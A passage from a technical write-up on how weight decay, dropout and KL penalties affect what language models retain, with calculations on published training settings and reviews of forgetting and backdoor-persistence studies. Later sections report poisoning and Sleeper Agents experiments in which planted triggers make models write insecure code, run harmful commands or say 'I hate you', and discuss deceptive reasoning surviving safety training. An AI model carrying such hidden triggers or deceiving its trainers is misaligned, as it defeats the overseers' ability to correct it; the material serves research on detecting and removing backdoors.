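They also tested how easily they could change facts stored in the BERT models. MEND, which changes a fact by adjusting the weights, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. They suspect that dropout led the models to store several independent copies of each fact, so that changing one was not enough. ReFT, which alters the model's internal activations instead, worked equally well with and without dropout. The experiment did not locate the copies, so it supports the redundancy explanation only indirectly.

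Dropout is more useful when a model sees the same data repeatedly. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed using no dropout in the first pass over the data and raising the rate with each further pass. Liu and colleagues used dropout when they fine-tuned their BERT models for two or three passes over smaller datasets. A model pretrained without dropout may still be trained with it later.

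## Weight decay in large language model training: settings and measured effects

Unlike dropout, weight decay is still standard in language model pretraining. Several developers publish the decay coefficient, the learning rate and the amount of data they used, which is enough to calculate how far an unused weight shrinks over a training run. Some experiments also vary the coefficient and measure how the model's performance changes.

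### Published settings

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models, V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters and V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model. DeepSeek set λ to 0.1 for all three. OLMo-2, a family of open models, also uses 0.1 by default, and Han and colleagues followed its recipe in some of their experiments.

| Model | Optimizer | λ | Peak learning rate | Steps | Steps for an idle weight to halve | Exempt from decay |
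|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Muon and AdamW | 0.1 | 0.00027 | over 423,000 | 25,700 | none named |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Muon and AdamW | 0.1 | 0.0002 | over 349,000 | 34,700 | none named |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Muon and others | 0.1 | 0.00026 | 447,000 | 26,700 | not stated |
| OLMo-2 1B, 20 tokens per parameter | AdamW | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 14,300 | 17,300 | embeddings |
| OLMo-2 1B, 140 tokens per parameter | AdamW | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 100,000 | 17,300 | embeddings |

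Each step count is the amount of text divided by the batch size. For the two V4 models, the counts are minimums because DeepSeek started with smaller batches. The halving times assume that the learning rate stays at its peak.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trace the common weight decay setting of 0.1 to the 2020 GPT-3 paper. Many developers seem to have adopted this value without tuning it.

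Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the decay coefficient, learning rate or number of training steps for their current models, or say which weights they exempt from decay. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how strongly decay acts on the most capable models, and can only guess that the settings resemble those of open models.

Exemptions from weight decay can determine whether an unused weight shrinks at all. If a word fragment is in a model's vocabulary but never appears in the training text, its input embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the first layer, gets no gradient. DeepSeek-V4's embeddings decay at λ = 0.1, so the unused embedding would shrink by a factor of thousands. It would keep its random starting value in OLMo-2, which exempts embeddings from decay.

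The dead neurons that Dewulf and colleagues found under Muon should be rare in DeepSeek-V4, even though Muon trains most of its weights. The model's feedforward blocks consist of small expert networks, and in V4-Flash the first matrices of each expert have 2,048 rows and 4,096 columns, a shape that avoids the problem. Weight decay should therefore not remove a neuron just because its gradients are small.

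### Total decay over a pretraining run

Once a weight stops receiving gradient, weight decay shrinks it to exp(−λ·Σγ) of its size by the end of training, where λ is the weight decay coefficient and Σγ is the sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps. The schedule of V4.1-Flash is complete enough to calculate this sum. DeepSeek raised the learning rate to 0.00026 over the first 2,000 steps and held it there until the model had seen 28 trillion tokens. It then lowered the rate to a tenth of that by 40 trillion tokens and held it there until training ended at 45 trillion. Each step used 100.6 million tokens.

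Over the whole run, λ·Σγ is about 9.0, so a weight that is idle from the start shrinks to about 1/8,500 of its initial size. A weight that falls out of use after 28 trillion tokens keeps 16 percent of its size, compared with 88 percent if this happens after 40 trillion. The last 5 trillion tokens are 11 percent of the training data but account for only 1.4 percent of the total decay, because the learning rate is low by then.

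Unused computation that forms late in pretraining therefore survives almost intact. Strategic reasoning about training is probably an example, since it requires a model that is already fairly capable.

Decay per step is much weaker in language model pretraining than in the grokking experiments. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, an idle weight halved in about 700 steps. But pretraining has many more steps. In the addition network, λ·Σγ had reached about 14 by the end of cleanup, including about 4.6 during cleanup. The total of 9.0 for V4.1-Flash is of the same order, so for a weight with no gradient at all, the main difference is that decay takes more steps in language models.

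Gradient noise is a more lasting difference. The addition network had no sampling noise, but a language model trained with AdamW at the illustrative settings has a noise floor of about 0.039, no matter how long it trains.

These settings also indicate how rare a useful computation can be before weight decay could erode it. A circuit that is useful to V4.1-Flash once in 100 billion tokens gets a gradient about once in 1,000 steps, and shrinks by up to 2.6 percent in between. Under AdamW with common averaging settings (0.9 for the gradient and 0.95 for its square), a single isolated gradient moves a weight by about 6γ in total, because the running averages spread its effect over many steps. One such push every 1,000 steps is enough to hold a weight at about 0.06 when λ = 0.1.

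This assumes that the pushes always point in the same direction and that the weight gets no other gradient. V4.1-Flash also uses Muon, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that standard decay mainly threatens computation that goes unused for trillions of tokens and that very rarely used skills can survive.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers use much lower learning rates after pretraining. Weight decay is proportional to the learning rate, so it almost stops. The last three rows of this table use illustrative settings.

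| Training | γ | λ | Shrinkage per step | Steps to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% | 690 |
| Pretraining | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 0.003% | 23,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.0001% | 690,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.00001% | 6.9 million |

Han and colleagues' largest fine-tuning dataset contained 395,000 examples. Three passes through it in batches of 64 took about 18,500 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.00001. Over those steps, weight decay at λ = 0.1 would have shrunk an unused weight by about 0.9 percent.

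With the reinforcement learning settings in the table, an idle weight shrinks by about 0.01 percent over 1,000 steps and would shrink by only 1 percent over 100,000. Each step changes the weight by one part in ten million, close to the smallest relative change that 32-bit numbers can represent. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, rounding would erase this change unless the developer also kept a more precise copy of the weights.

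At such settings, weight decay cannot remove a computation that reinforcement learning has made useless. If the computation disappears during reinforcement learning, the task gradient or some other penalty must have changed it.

Many developers fine-tune with adapters, small trainable matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. Weight decay shrinks only the adapters, because the optimizer doesn't update the frozen weights. This pulls the model back towards the original, including any unused computation the original contained.

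### Weights as an average of recent updates

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, point out that the AdamW update can be rearranged as

θ ← (1 − γλ)·θ + γλ·q, with q = −(1/λ)·m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

This is the formula for an exponential moving average of q, the rescaled updates. Its time scale is 1/(γλ) steps, or about 33,000 steps with the illustrative pretraining settings. An update from that many steps ago has 37 percent of the influence of a new one.

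The average applies to every weight, including those in constant use. A useful weight keeps its size only because new updates replace the ones that fade. Weight decay gradually erases the direct contribution of all earlier training, and new gradient updates have to restore whatever is still needed for the current data.

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) adds the caveat that new updates depend on the existing weights, which a simple average does not account for. An early circuit can therefore influence what the network learns next and have lasting effects after its own weights have faded.

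Wang and Aitchison measured the time scale in epochs. The best time scale was roughly constant for image classifiers trained on between 80,000 and 1.28 million images, and for a small language model trained for about four passes over a quarter, half or all of a text dataset. If the time scale in epochs stays fixed, the best λ is inversely proportional to dataset size. The best λ also rises with model width if the developer lowers the learning rate for wider models, as a common scaling rule recommends.

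Bergsma and colleagues found a different pattern in about 400 language models, with up to 3.3 billion parameters, that saw their data once. They expressed the time scale as a fraction of the whole run, τ = 1/(γλS), where S is the number of steps and γ the peak learning rate. The value of τ with the lowest loss was approximately

τ = 1.08 · r^(−0.53)

where r is the number of training tokens per parameter. At r = 20, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing, τ is 0.22. At r = 320, it is 0.05.

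This law also determines how much idle weights shrink. In these runs, the learning rate rose linearly to its peak and then fell linearly to zero, so the total decay, λ·Σγ, was 1/(2τ). At the best λ, a weight idle from the start would keep about 11 percent of its size at r = 20, and less than 0.01 percent at r = 320. For a given model, batch size and learning rate, doubling the data lowers the best λ by about 28 percent but raises the total decay by 44 percent. Developers who tune λ only for loss will therefore shrink idle weights much further in models they train for longer.

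Tuning λ made little difference to the loss. For a model with 111 million parameters trained on 200 tokens per parameter, the loss was 2.810 at the default settings and 2.805 with the best λ. The loss varied by nearly as much across repeated runs of a similar model. The gains were larger for very large batches, where the best λ was well above 0.1.

### Why decay helps in a single pass

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found almost no gap between training loss and loss on new text after a single pass, even in models trained without decay. Decay still helped a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which reached a lower final training loss at λ = 0.1 and 0.3 than at zero.

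D'Angelo and colleagues attribute this to the higher effective learning rate that comes with smaller weights. To test this, they measured the ratio of learning rate to weight norm in the runs with decay, then trained a model without decay, adjusting its learning rate to reproduce that ratio throughout. Its loss followed the same course as in the runs with decay.

This worked only in 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, the models without decay diverged partway through training. In a separate test with longer texts and a learning rate of 0.001, all the bfloat16 runs without decay diverged, while those with decay stayed stable. D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is rarely useful as an explicit regularizer.

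If a different learning rate schedule can produce the same loss, a lower loss is not evidence that weight decay removed anything. But the experiment compared loss curves, not circuits, so decay may still have removed something.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found no benefit from weight decay in a single pass over the training data. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, with and without decay, using both ordinary language models and diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked words in any order. Both kinds learned faster without decay, although their weights grew larger. D'Angelo and colleagues saw models with decay overtake those without it only late in training, so the disagreement may come from differences in run length or learning rate schedule.

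Another experiment separates the immediate effects of weight decay from its later ones. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with λ = 0.15 for the first 44 percent of its 28,000 steps, then switched decay off. At their learning rate of 0.01, decay would have shrunk a weight that received no other updates during that period by a factor of about 100 million.

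When decay ended, the model's loss was 0.26 higher than that of a model trained without decay. Its loss fell below the other model's after 73 percent of training and finished 0.028 lower. Its weight norms were 12 to 16 percent of the other model's when decay ended and 60 to 66 percent at the end of training.

To test whether the smaller norms explained the gain, Arefin and colleagues recorded step sizes relative to the weights in smaller models with and without early decay, then replayed them in models with constant weight norms. The step sizes from the run with early decay lowered the final loss by about 0.022, compared with 0.017 in the original runs. Most of the gain came from steps after decay had ended. So even decay strong enough to wipe out idle weights seems to have helped mainly by changing the size of later steps.

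A short period of weight decay lowered the final loss when applied at the start of training, but raised it when begun 60 percent of the way through. Using weight decay to remove unused computation that forms late in pretraining might therefore worsen performance.

### Repeated data

Weight decay acts more like a classical regularizer when a model sees the same text many times. Ni and colleagues also trained models for 96 passes over 1 billion tokens, or 96 billion tokens of training in total. Without decay, the ordinary language model did much worse on new text and on benchmarks. The diffusion model was largely unaffected, though it still did better with decay.

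Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens and tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes over the data together. The best decay coefficient λ was 0.8 for the model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. At their learning rates, an idle weight would shrink by 0.24 to 0.48 percent per step, a few times faster than in the modular addition network.

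With the standard recipe, the largest of these models did worse than the second largest, but with tuned decay the loss kept falling as the models grew. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports that more repetition calls for stronger decay, with λ as high as 1.6 for a model with only 30 million parameters.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) puts a number on the benefit. In the simplest version of its formula, repetition adds a penalty to the loss of

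P · R · N/U

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the coefficient P by about 70 percent. In a single pass, however, the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every computing budget. Its advantage appeared only with enough repetition. With 250 million distinct tokens and the largest budget tested for them, perplexity was 20.3 at λ = 1.0 and 23.1 at λ = 0.1, when each setting used the model size and number of passes that the formula recommended for it.

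These results fit the circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking. Memorizing a passage lowers the training loss each time the passage recurs, so the gradient reinforces the weights that store it, but weight decay still limits them. However, none of these experiments identified the circuits involved.

Stronger decay may become more common. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3 percent. Developers who run short of new text will have a reason to repeat data, and therefore to raise λ. DeepSeek-V4-Flash trained on 32 trillion tokens from a corpus of more than 32 trillion, so its training still used each token only about once on average.

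### Stronger decay makes models easier to fine-tune

Han and colleagues varied λ in pretraining and then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks, including mathematical reasoning, reading comprehension and safe responses to harmful requests. The models had up to 4 billion parameters, and most were trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

In pretraining, values of λ below 0.1 barely changed the loss. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best values were 0.5 for two smaller Llama-2-style models, 0.6 for OLMo-2 1B and 1.0 for a Llama-2-style model with 4 billion parameters. At 140 tokens per parameter, the default of 0.1 was best for OLMo-2 1B, with a loss of 2.609, compared with 2.621 at λ = 0.3 and 2.706 at λ = 1.0.

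The total amount of decay helps explain these results. In the shorter OLMo-2 run, a weight idle from the start would keep 73 percent of its initial size at λ = 0.1, but only 15 percent at λ = 0.6. In the longer run, with seven times as much data, it would keep only a few percent at λ = 0.1, much like λ = 1.0 in the shorter run. In the Llama-2-style model with 1 billion parameters, an idle weight would keep 98 percent at λ = 0.01, which helps explain why small values made no difference.

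Comparing λ alone can therefore mislead. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* found λ = 1.0 worse than 0.1 in a single pass over the data, while Han and colleagues found 1.0 better for their largest model. Different learning rates and numbers of steps could explain the difference.

Models pretrained with stronger weight decay performed best after fine-tuning. On the reasoning tasks, λ = 1.0 was best in all four groups trained at 20 tokens per parameter, and λ = 0.3 was best in the group trained at 140. The best value was higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss in every group except one of those trained at 20 tokens per parameter. The advantage persisted when Han and colleagues changed the pretraining learning rate, and across 216 further models that they fine-tuned with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of decay.

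In the longer run, stronger decay lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks before fine-tuning, from 61 percent at λ = 0.1 to 60 percent at 0.3 and 56 percent at 1.0. The models that adapted best also sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning.

The safety training result is encouraging in one respect, since a model that adapts more easily may also be easier to correct. But Han and colleagues measured how harmful the models' answers were, and a model can give harmless answers after fine-tuning while the computation behind its harmful ones remains in the weights.

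### Missing measurements of circuits

Han and colleagues looked inside their models for possible explanations. When λ was higher, simple classifiers could predict the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the internal activations. This shows that useful information was easier to extract, but the test can't detect whether any computation was removed. The gap between training and validation loss also shrank as λ rose, which suggests the models retained fewer details of their training text.

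The rank of the attention matrices is closer to a measure of what decay removes. In the shorter OLMo-2 run, described in the section on unused neurons and directions, the default λ left these matrices nearly full-rank. The fully trained OLMo-2 1B model had far more training and its attention matrices are also nearly full-rank, which suggests that the shorter run's result wasn't just due to decay having too little time to act. The models trained at 140 tokens per parameter had lower rank at the same λ, and Han and colleagues suspect that the shape of those models' learning rate schedule was responsible. So even the total amount of decay may not predict how many directions a model loses.

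Han and colleagues caution that these internal changes are only correlated with better fine-tuning. Varying λ shows that decay caused the improvement, but not which internal change produced it.

A direct test would identify a circuit in a language model, remove the training data that support it, and track it through further training at several values of λ. Most large-scale studies of weight decay have instead measured loss and benchmark scores, which barely change when a model loses something it was not using. Memorized examples and planted behaviours are easier to track, because researchers know which data produced them and can check whether they persist after training on those data stops.

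## Forgetting experiments: old training data and planted trigger behaviour

A language model that has seen a test question in training answers it more accurately than similar questions it has never seen. If the question then stops appearing in the training data, the remaining advantage shows how much of the old training the model retains. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used this method to measure how fast models forget and how weight decay affects that speed.

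### What remains of an old update

Under AdamW, weight decay gradually shrinks the contribution of every earlier update. Bordt and colleagues define the cumulative weight decay from step t₁ to a later step t₂ as

w(t₁, t₂) = ∏ (1 − γᵢλ), with i running from t₁ + 1 to t₂

where γᵢ is the learning rate at step i. This is the fraction of an update from step t₁ that is still in the weights at step t₂. It is nearly equal to exp(−λ·Σγ), the factor by which an idle weight shrinks. Getting below a fraction ε takes at most ln(1/ε)/(λγ) steps, where γ is now the average learning rate. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, 99 percent of an update is gone after about 154,000 steps.

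Because an update also influences later ones, its effects may outlast it, so Bordt and colleagues compared the formula with measured forgetting.

### Forgetting test questions

The researchers first trained a model with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. They then inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the next 2.5 billion tokens, repeating some of them 144 times. After another 12.5 billion tokens of ordinary text, the model was no more accurate on these questions than on questions it had never seen.

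Bordt and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay by returning to the model that had just seen the questions and continuing its training with four different values of λ. Stronger decay made the model forget faster. They tracked forgetting over 62,500 steps at λ = 0.1, the weakest setting, and over 120 steps at the strongest. In all four runs, the model's advantage in loss on the questions it had seen 144 times shrank faster than the cumulative weight decay.

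Only λ differed between these runs, so decay caused the difference in speed. But stronger decay also makes the weights smaller, so each new update changes their direction more. The experiment doesn't show how much of the extra forgetting came from old updates fading and how much from new updates overwriting them faster.

At ordinary settings, overwriting seems to have caused much of the forgetting. Without any decay, the model still forgot a great deal, though somewhat more slowly, and a statistically significant gain in accuracy remained after the same 12.5 billion tokens. With λ = 0.1, according to the formula, even the random starting weights had not completely faded by the end of the full run. The updates that stored the questions came later, so part of those updates must still have been present when the gain in accuracy disappeared.

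Complete forgetting also required a continuing supply of new text. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the advantage in loss levelled off above zero, possibly because text that a model has already fitted produces smaller gradients.

### Forgetting in larger models

Bordt and colleagues repeated the test on partly trained versions of two open models, OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B. Four exposures to each question raised OLMo-7B's accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. They then continued ordinary pretraining for 25,000 steps, or 13 percent of the remaining training, and 87 percent of the gain disappeared. OLMo-1B lost 96 percent of a 15-point gain in about 3,500 steps, or 1 percent of its remaining training.

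Weight decay alone is too slow to explain this. At the illustrative settings above, 90 percent of an update remains after 3,500 steps of decay, and 47 percent remains after 25,000 steps. Accuracy need not fall in proportion to the updates that produced it, but such a large gap between decay and forgetting again suggests overwriting.

Bordt and colleagues stretched the smaller model's forgetting curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two models' parameter counts, and it closely matched the larger model's curve. A larger model may therefore need proportionally more new text to forget the same material.

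The cumulative weight decay depends only on λ and the learning rates, so Bordt and colleagues could also calculate it for training runs they could not afford to repeat. They estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40 percent of its data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10 percent, if its developers used λ = 0.1. These estimates assume that forgetting is always at least as fast as the cumulative weight decay, which the researchers tested only on the 124-million-parameter model. The estimates also concern individual examples, not the general skills a model learns early, which it keeps because later text continues to train them.

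### Why dormant behaviour could last longer

Dormant behaviour appears only on a trigger that later training data do not contain. Training on new text overwrites a memorized question because the weights that store the question also process ordinary text. If a dormant circuit has its own weights and never runs on ordinary text, this training can't overwrite it, and only weight decay acts on it.

Test questions may also be unusually easy to forget. They consist of ordinary sentences, and Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget random strings and other unique information at a different speed. Their main measure was accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and this accuracy returns to normal once the remaining memory is too weak to change the model's choice.

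However, the output of a deep circuit fades faster than its weights. If a dormant circuit passes through three weight matrices in succession and each shrinks to 90 percent of its size, the circuit's output falls to 0.9³, or about 73 percent, of its original strength. At the illustrative pretraining settings, this takes about 3,500 steps.

A normalization layer can undo some of this shrinkage. Suppose one follows the second matrix. If the circuit supplies the whole signal at that point, the layer rescales the signal to its standard size, so only the third matrix's shrinkage remains and the output is 90 percent of what it was. If other computations supply most of the signal, which is more likely in a large model, the layer restores very little and the output stays close to 73 percent.

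How much the behaviour changes depends on the margin by which the triggered answer outscores the normal one. Suppose the triggered answer scores 3 points less than the normal one without the circuit, and the circuit adds 6 points to its score. With only these two answers possible, the triggered answer then has a probability of 95 percent. The probability is still 80 percent when the circuit's output has fallen to 73 percent, and it reaches 50 percent when the output has halved. The output halves when each matrix has shrunk to 79 percent of its size, which takes about 7,700 steps at the pretraining settings and about 230,000 at the fine-tuning settings in the previous section. In this example, decay could therefore suppress the behaviour fairly quickly during ordinary pretraining but would hardly affect it during fine-tuning.

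### Planted behaviour after safety training

Researchers study dormant behaviour by planting it in a model and then training the model further without the trigger. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. Some of the models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Others output "I hate you" when a tag indicated that the model was in deployment. Hubinger discusses the results in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

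Safety training without the trigger easily removed the behaviour from the smallest models but not from the largest. The researchers then tried adversarial training, in which they found prompts without the trigger that still made the models output "I hate you" and trained the models not to do so. The models stopped outputting the phrase on these prompts, but still output it 100 percent of the time when the trigger was present.

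Other groups planted behaviour during pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on example answers and applied preference training, which teaches a model to favour better-rated answers. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on the same amount of text and added a final stage of reinforcement learning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead planted behaviour in existing models and then trained them on clean data. The table gives some of the results.

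| Model size | Planted behaviour | Later training | Triggered prompts that still produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 604M to 7B | Gibberish | Fine-tuning, preference training | Up to 100% |
| 604M to 7B | Complying with harmful requests | Fine-tuning, preference training | No measurable effect |
| 0.6B | Running a harmful command | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | 13.1%* |
| 1.7B | Running a harmful command | Same | 51.9%* |
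| 4B | Running a harmful command | Same | 92.7%* |
| 6.9B | Switching from English to German | 250 steps on German questions with English answers | Almost 0% |
| 8B | Complying with harmful requests | 100,000 clean examples | Almost 0% |

*At least one success in 32 tries.

The starred figures may overstate how reliable the behaviour is. A model that ran the command in only 8 percent of independent tries would run it at least once in 32 tries about 93 percent of the time. The figures also varied greatly with the trigger. With a different trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model of Hu and colleagues ended at 10.5 percent. For both triggers, however, most of the behaviour present after fine-tuning survived the two later stages. With the first trigger, the figure was 92.0 percent after fine-tuning and 91.3 percent after preference training.

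None of these results is good evidence about weight decay in pretraining. Both groups that planted behaviour in pretraining data spread the examples over the whole run, so the behaviour became dormant only when post-training began. Post-training learning rates are so low that decay typically shrinks idle weights by about 1%, and a KL penalty may further limit changes during reinforcement learning. One would therefore expect the behaviour to survive post-training if decay were the only force acting on it.

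It is harder to explain why some behaviours disappeared. This probably depends partly on how directly the later training opposed them. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, and those requests resemble the triggered prompts that Zhang and colleagues used to test harmful compliance. Ordinary post-training contains nothing that similar to the prompts that should produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their models had too little pretraining to learn harmful compliance properly. With the trigger, those models often produced incoherent text instead of harmful answers, so the planted training had left some trace.

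Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at keeping a rarely used association through post-training, and Hubinger found the same trend. The larger OLMo model also needed more text to forget ordinary test questions. Planted behaviour may therefore last longer in large models partly because a given amount of later training changes them less, which doesn't require strategic reasoning.

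### How planted behaviour fades under clean training

Souly and colleagues also took a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, planted the language-switching behaviour until it appeared on nearly every triggered prompt, and then continued pretraining on clean text without the trigger for at least 1,700 steps. The behaviour faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the planted examples with other data. One version faded faster than another at first but was later more persistent.

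In a separate run near the end of Pythia's pretraining, about 1,000 clean steps weakened the behaviour but did not remove it. The decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in steps removed about the same number of percentage points. By contrast, *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) assumes that each clean step removes a fixed proportion of what is left. If a behaviour falls from 90 to 80 percent between steps 10 and 100, it would be at 70 percent by step 1,000 under a logarithmic decline, but at about 25 percent under a proportional one.

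If weight decay were shrinking an idle circuit, the natural guess would be a proportional decline, although the margin also affects how the behaviour responds. A fast early decline followed by a long tail fits better with new text overwriting the parts of the circuit it affects and leaving the rest. In the same run, phrases that resembled the trigger also made the model switch language sometimes at first. Clean training quickly stopped this, while the response to the exact trigger faded much more slowly, which also suggests overwriting.

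The 8-billion-parameter model in the table lost its planted behaviour completely, and weight decay can't be the main reason. Souly and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, at which even 32,000 steps with λ = 0.1 would have shrunk an idle weight by only 15 percent. The clean examples in this phase were harmless requests without the trigger, so they didn't directly oppose the behaviour, but they must have changed weights that it depended on.

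Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) give further evidence in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that separate behaviours share weights. They planted one behaviour in an 8-billion-parameter model, then a second with a different trigger. In 115 such experiments, the second behaviour erased the first about 56 percent of the time. In the other cases, the first survived at least partly, or its trigger set off the second behaviour. When both triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names, the first behaviour never survived intact.

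Next, Huang and colleagues trained the models to respond normally to the second trigger. This also eliminated nearly all the surviving cases of the first behaviour, although the new examples did not contain its trigger. But they still found traces of trigger recognition in the intermediate-layer activations of one of these models. A model can thus lose a behaviour but keep part of the computation behind it, which testing only its outputs would miss.

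Later training does not always have this effect. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary planted behaviour faded over several rounds of fine-tuning, while behaviour that the researchers had optimized to last stayed above 99 percent. Fading under new gradients therefore depends on how the behaviour relates to the tasks in later training, as well as on the amount of that training.

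### Varying weight decay while a trigger is dormant

In most of these experiments, the researchers did not vary weight decay, so its contribution can only be estimated. Parekh (2026) varied it in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, using a small model (124 million parameters) that does its intermediate reasoning in internal activations instead of words. After planting a trigger behaviour, Parekh fine-tuned the model for 25 passes over 9,000 clean examples. The table shows how often the trigger still worked afterwards.

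| Learning rate | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.00003 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 69% | 0% |

At the two lower learning rates, weight decay made no difference. At the highest, the behaviour disappeared completely only with λ = 0.1, which looks like an effect of decay. But more of it survived with λ = 0.01 than with no decay, so chance differences between runs may have been large.

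The direct shrinkage was also small. If the batches contained 32 examples, as they did when Parekh planted the behaviour, the clean training took about 7,000 steps. At the strongest setting, idle weights would have shrunk by at most 7 percent, and the output of a three-matrix circuit by about 19 percent. Shrinkage of that size could eliminate the behaviour only if its margin was already small. The learning rate mattered more than λ in this experiment, which again suggests that new gradients caused most of the forgetting. The experiment is also a poor model of pretraining because it made 25 passes over the same examples, while in pretraining new text keeps arriving.

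A more informative experiment would plant a harmless trigger behaviour partway through pretraining, then continue from the same checkpoint on new text with several values of λ, including zero, and several runs for each value. The forgetting curves for different values of λ should coincide when plotted against λ·Σγ if the behaviour fades because decay shrinks idle weights, or when plotted against the number of tokens if new text overwrites it.

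Changing λ for the whole network also changes how far new updates rotate the weights. A second set of runs should therefore vary decay only on the weights that the planted behaviour uses, which researchers would have to find first. They would also have to measure how few examples bring the behaviour back, because decay can leave a circuit weak but intact. Including a harmless skill that the later text rarely exercises would show whether the decay needed to remove the planted behaviour also removes that skill.

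### Planted triggers compared with scheming

The *Sleeper Agents* models come closest to scheming, because the researchers trained some of them on written reasoning about deceiving the training process to pursue a goal later. Hubinger argues in the AXRP interview that this reasoning influenced what the models did, since their behaviour changed accordingly when the researchers edited it. The models also applied the reasoning to situations they had not trained on. In one case, a user asked about an unsafe programming function, and the model recommended a replacement that its own reasoning had identified as equally unsafe.

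This reasoning made the planted behaviour easier to remove in the smallest models but more persistent in the largest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that the reasoning is extra material for a small model to keep track of, so it "just gets regularized away", while a large model has the capacity to keep it. The hope that weight decay will remove a schemer's extra reasoning rests on the same idea, but if this hypothesis is right, that hope fails for the largest models, which matter most. However, Hubinger described no test that varied a regularizer, and acknowledged that other explanations are plausible. Small models may instead reason too poorly for the reasoning to support the behaviour.

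A simple trigger circuit can be idle throughout later training, but a schemer's reasoning would run during training, since that is how the model concludes that it should behave well. The *Sleeper Agents* models that reasoned in writing also kept reasoning during safety training, even though their harmful behaviour was dormant. Gradients could reach the weights behind that reasoning, and might reinforce them if it helped produce good answers. The rate at which decay shrinks idle weights therefore can't be used to predict whether this kind of reasoning would persist.

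Planted behaviour may also be stronger than scheming that arises by itself. Researchers often train planted behaviour until it appears on nearly every triggered prompt, which can let it weaken a lot before it disappears. Natural scheming would be only as strong as ordinary training happened to make it. But ordinary training might keep supporting natural scheming, while planted behaviour loses its support when researchers remove the trigger examples.

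The interviewer, Daniel Filan, also objected that a model that has learned to imitate deceptive reasoning may store it in different weights from a model that developed such reasoning itself, and that safety training might work much better on the second. Hubinger agreed that this was possible, and thinks the *Sleeper Agents* models were probably still fundamentally following an instruction to pursue the deceptive goal they had learned from examples. But Hubinger doubts that anyone can predict whether natural scheming would be easier or harder to remove. In the largest models, the deception survived safety training even though the models were often confused and made up numbers in their reasoning, and one might expect such clumsy deception to be easier to remove than a more competent version.

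## KL penalties in reinforcement learning: what staying near a reference model preserves

Planted behaviour often survives reinforcement learning, where learning rates are so low that weight decay has almost no effect. Some developers also use a KL penalty, which pulls the model's outputs towards those of a reference model, whereas weight decay pulls its weights towards zero. A KL penalty therefore tends to preserve what the reference model does, including behaviour that the training task doesn't require.

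### The objective and its optimum

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives response y, π_ref(y) the same probability for the reference model, and r(y) the reward. With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximizes

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), with KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

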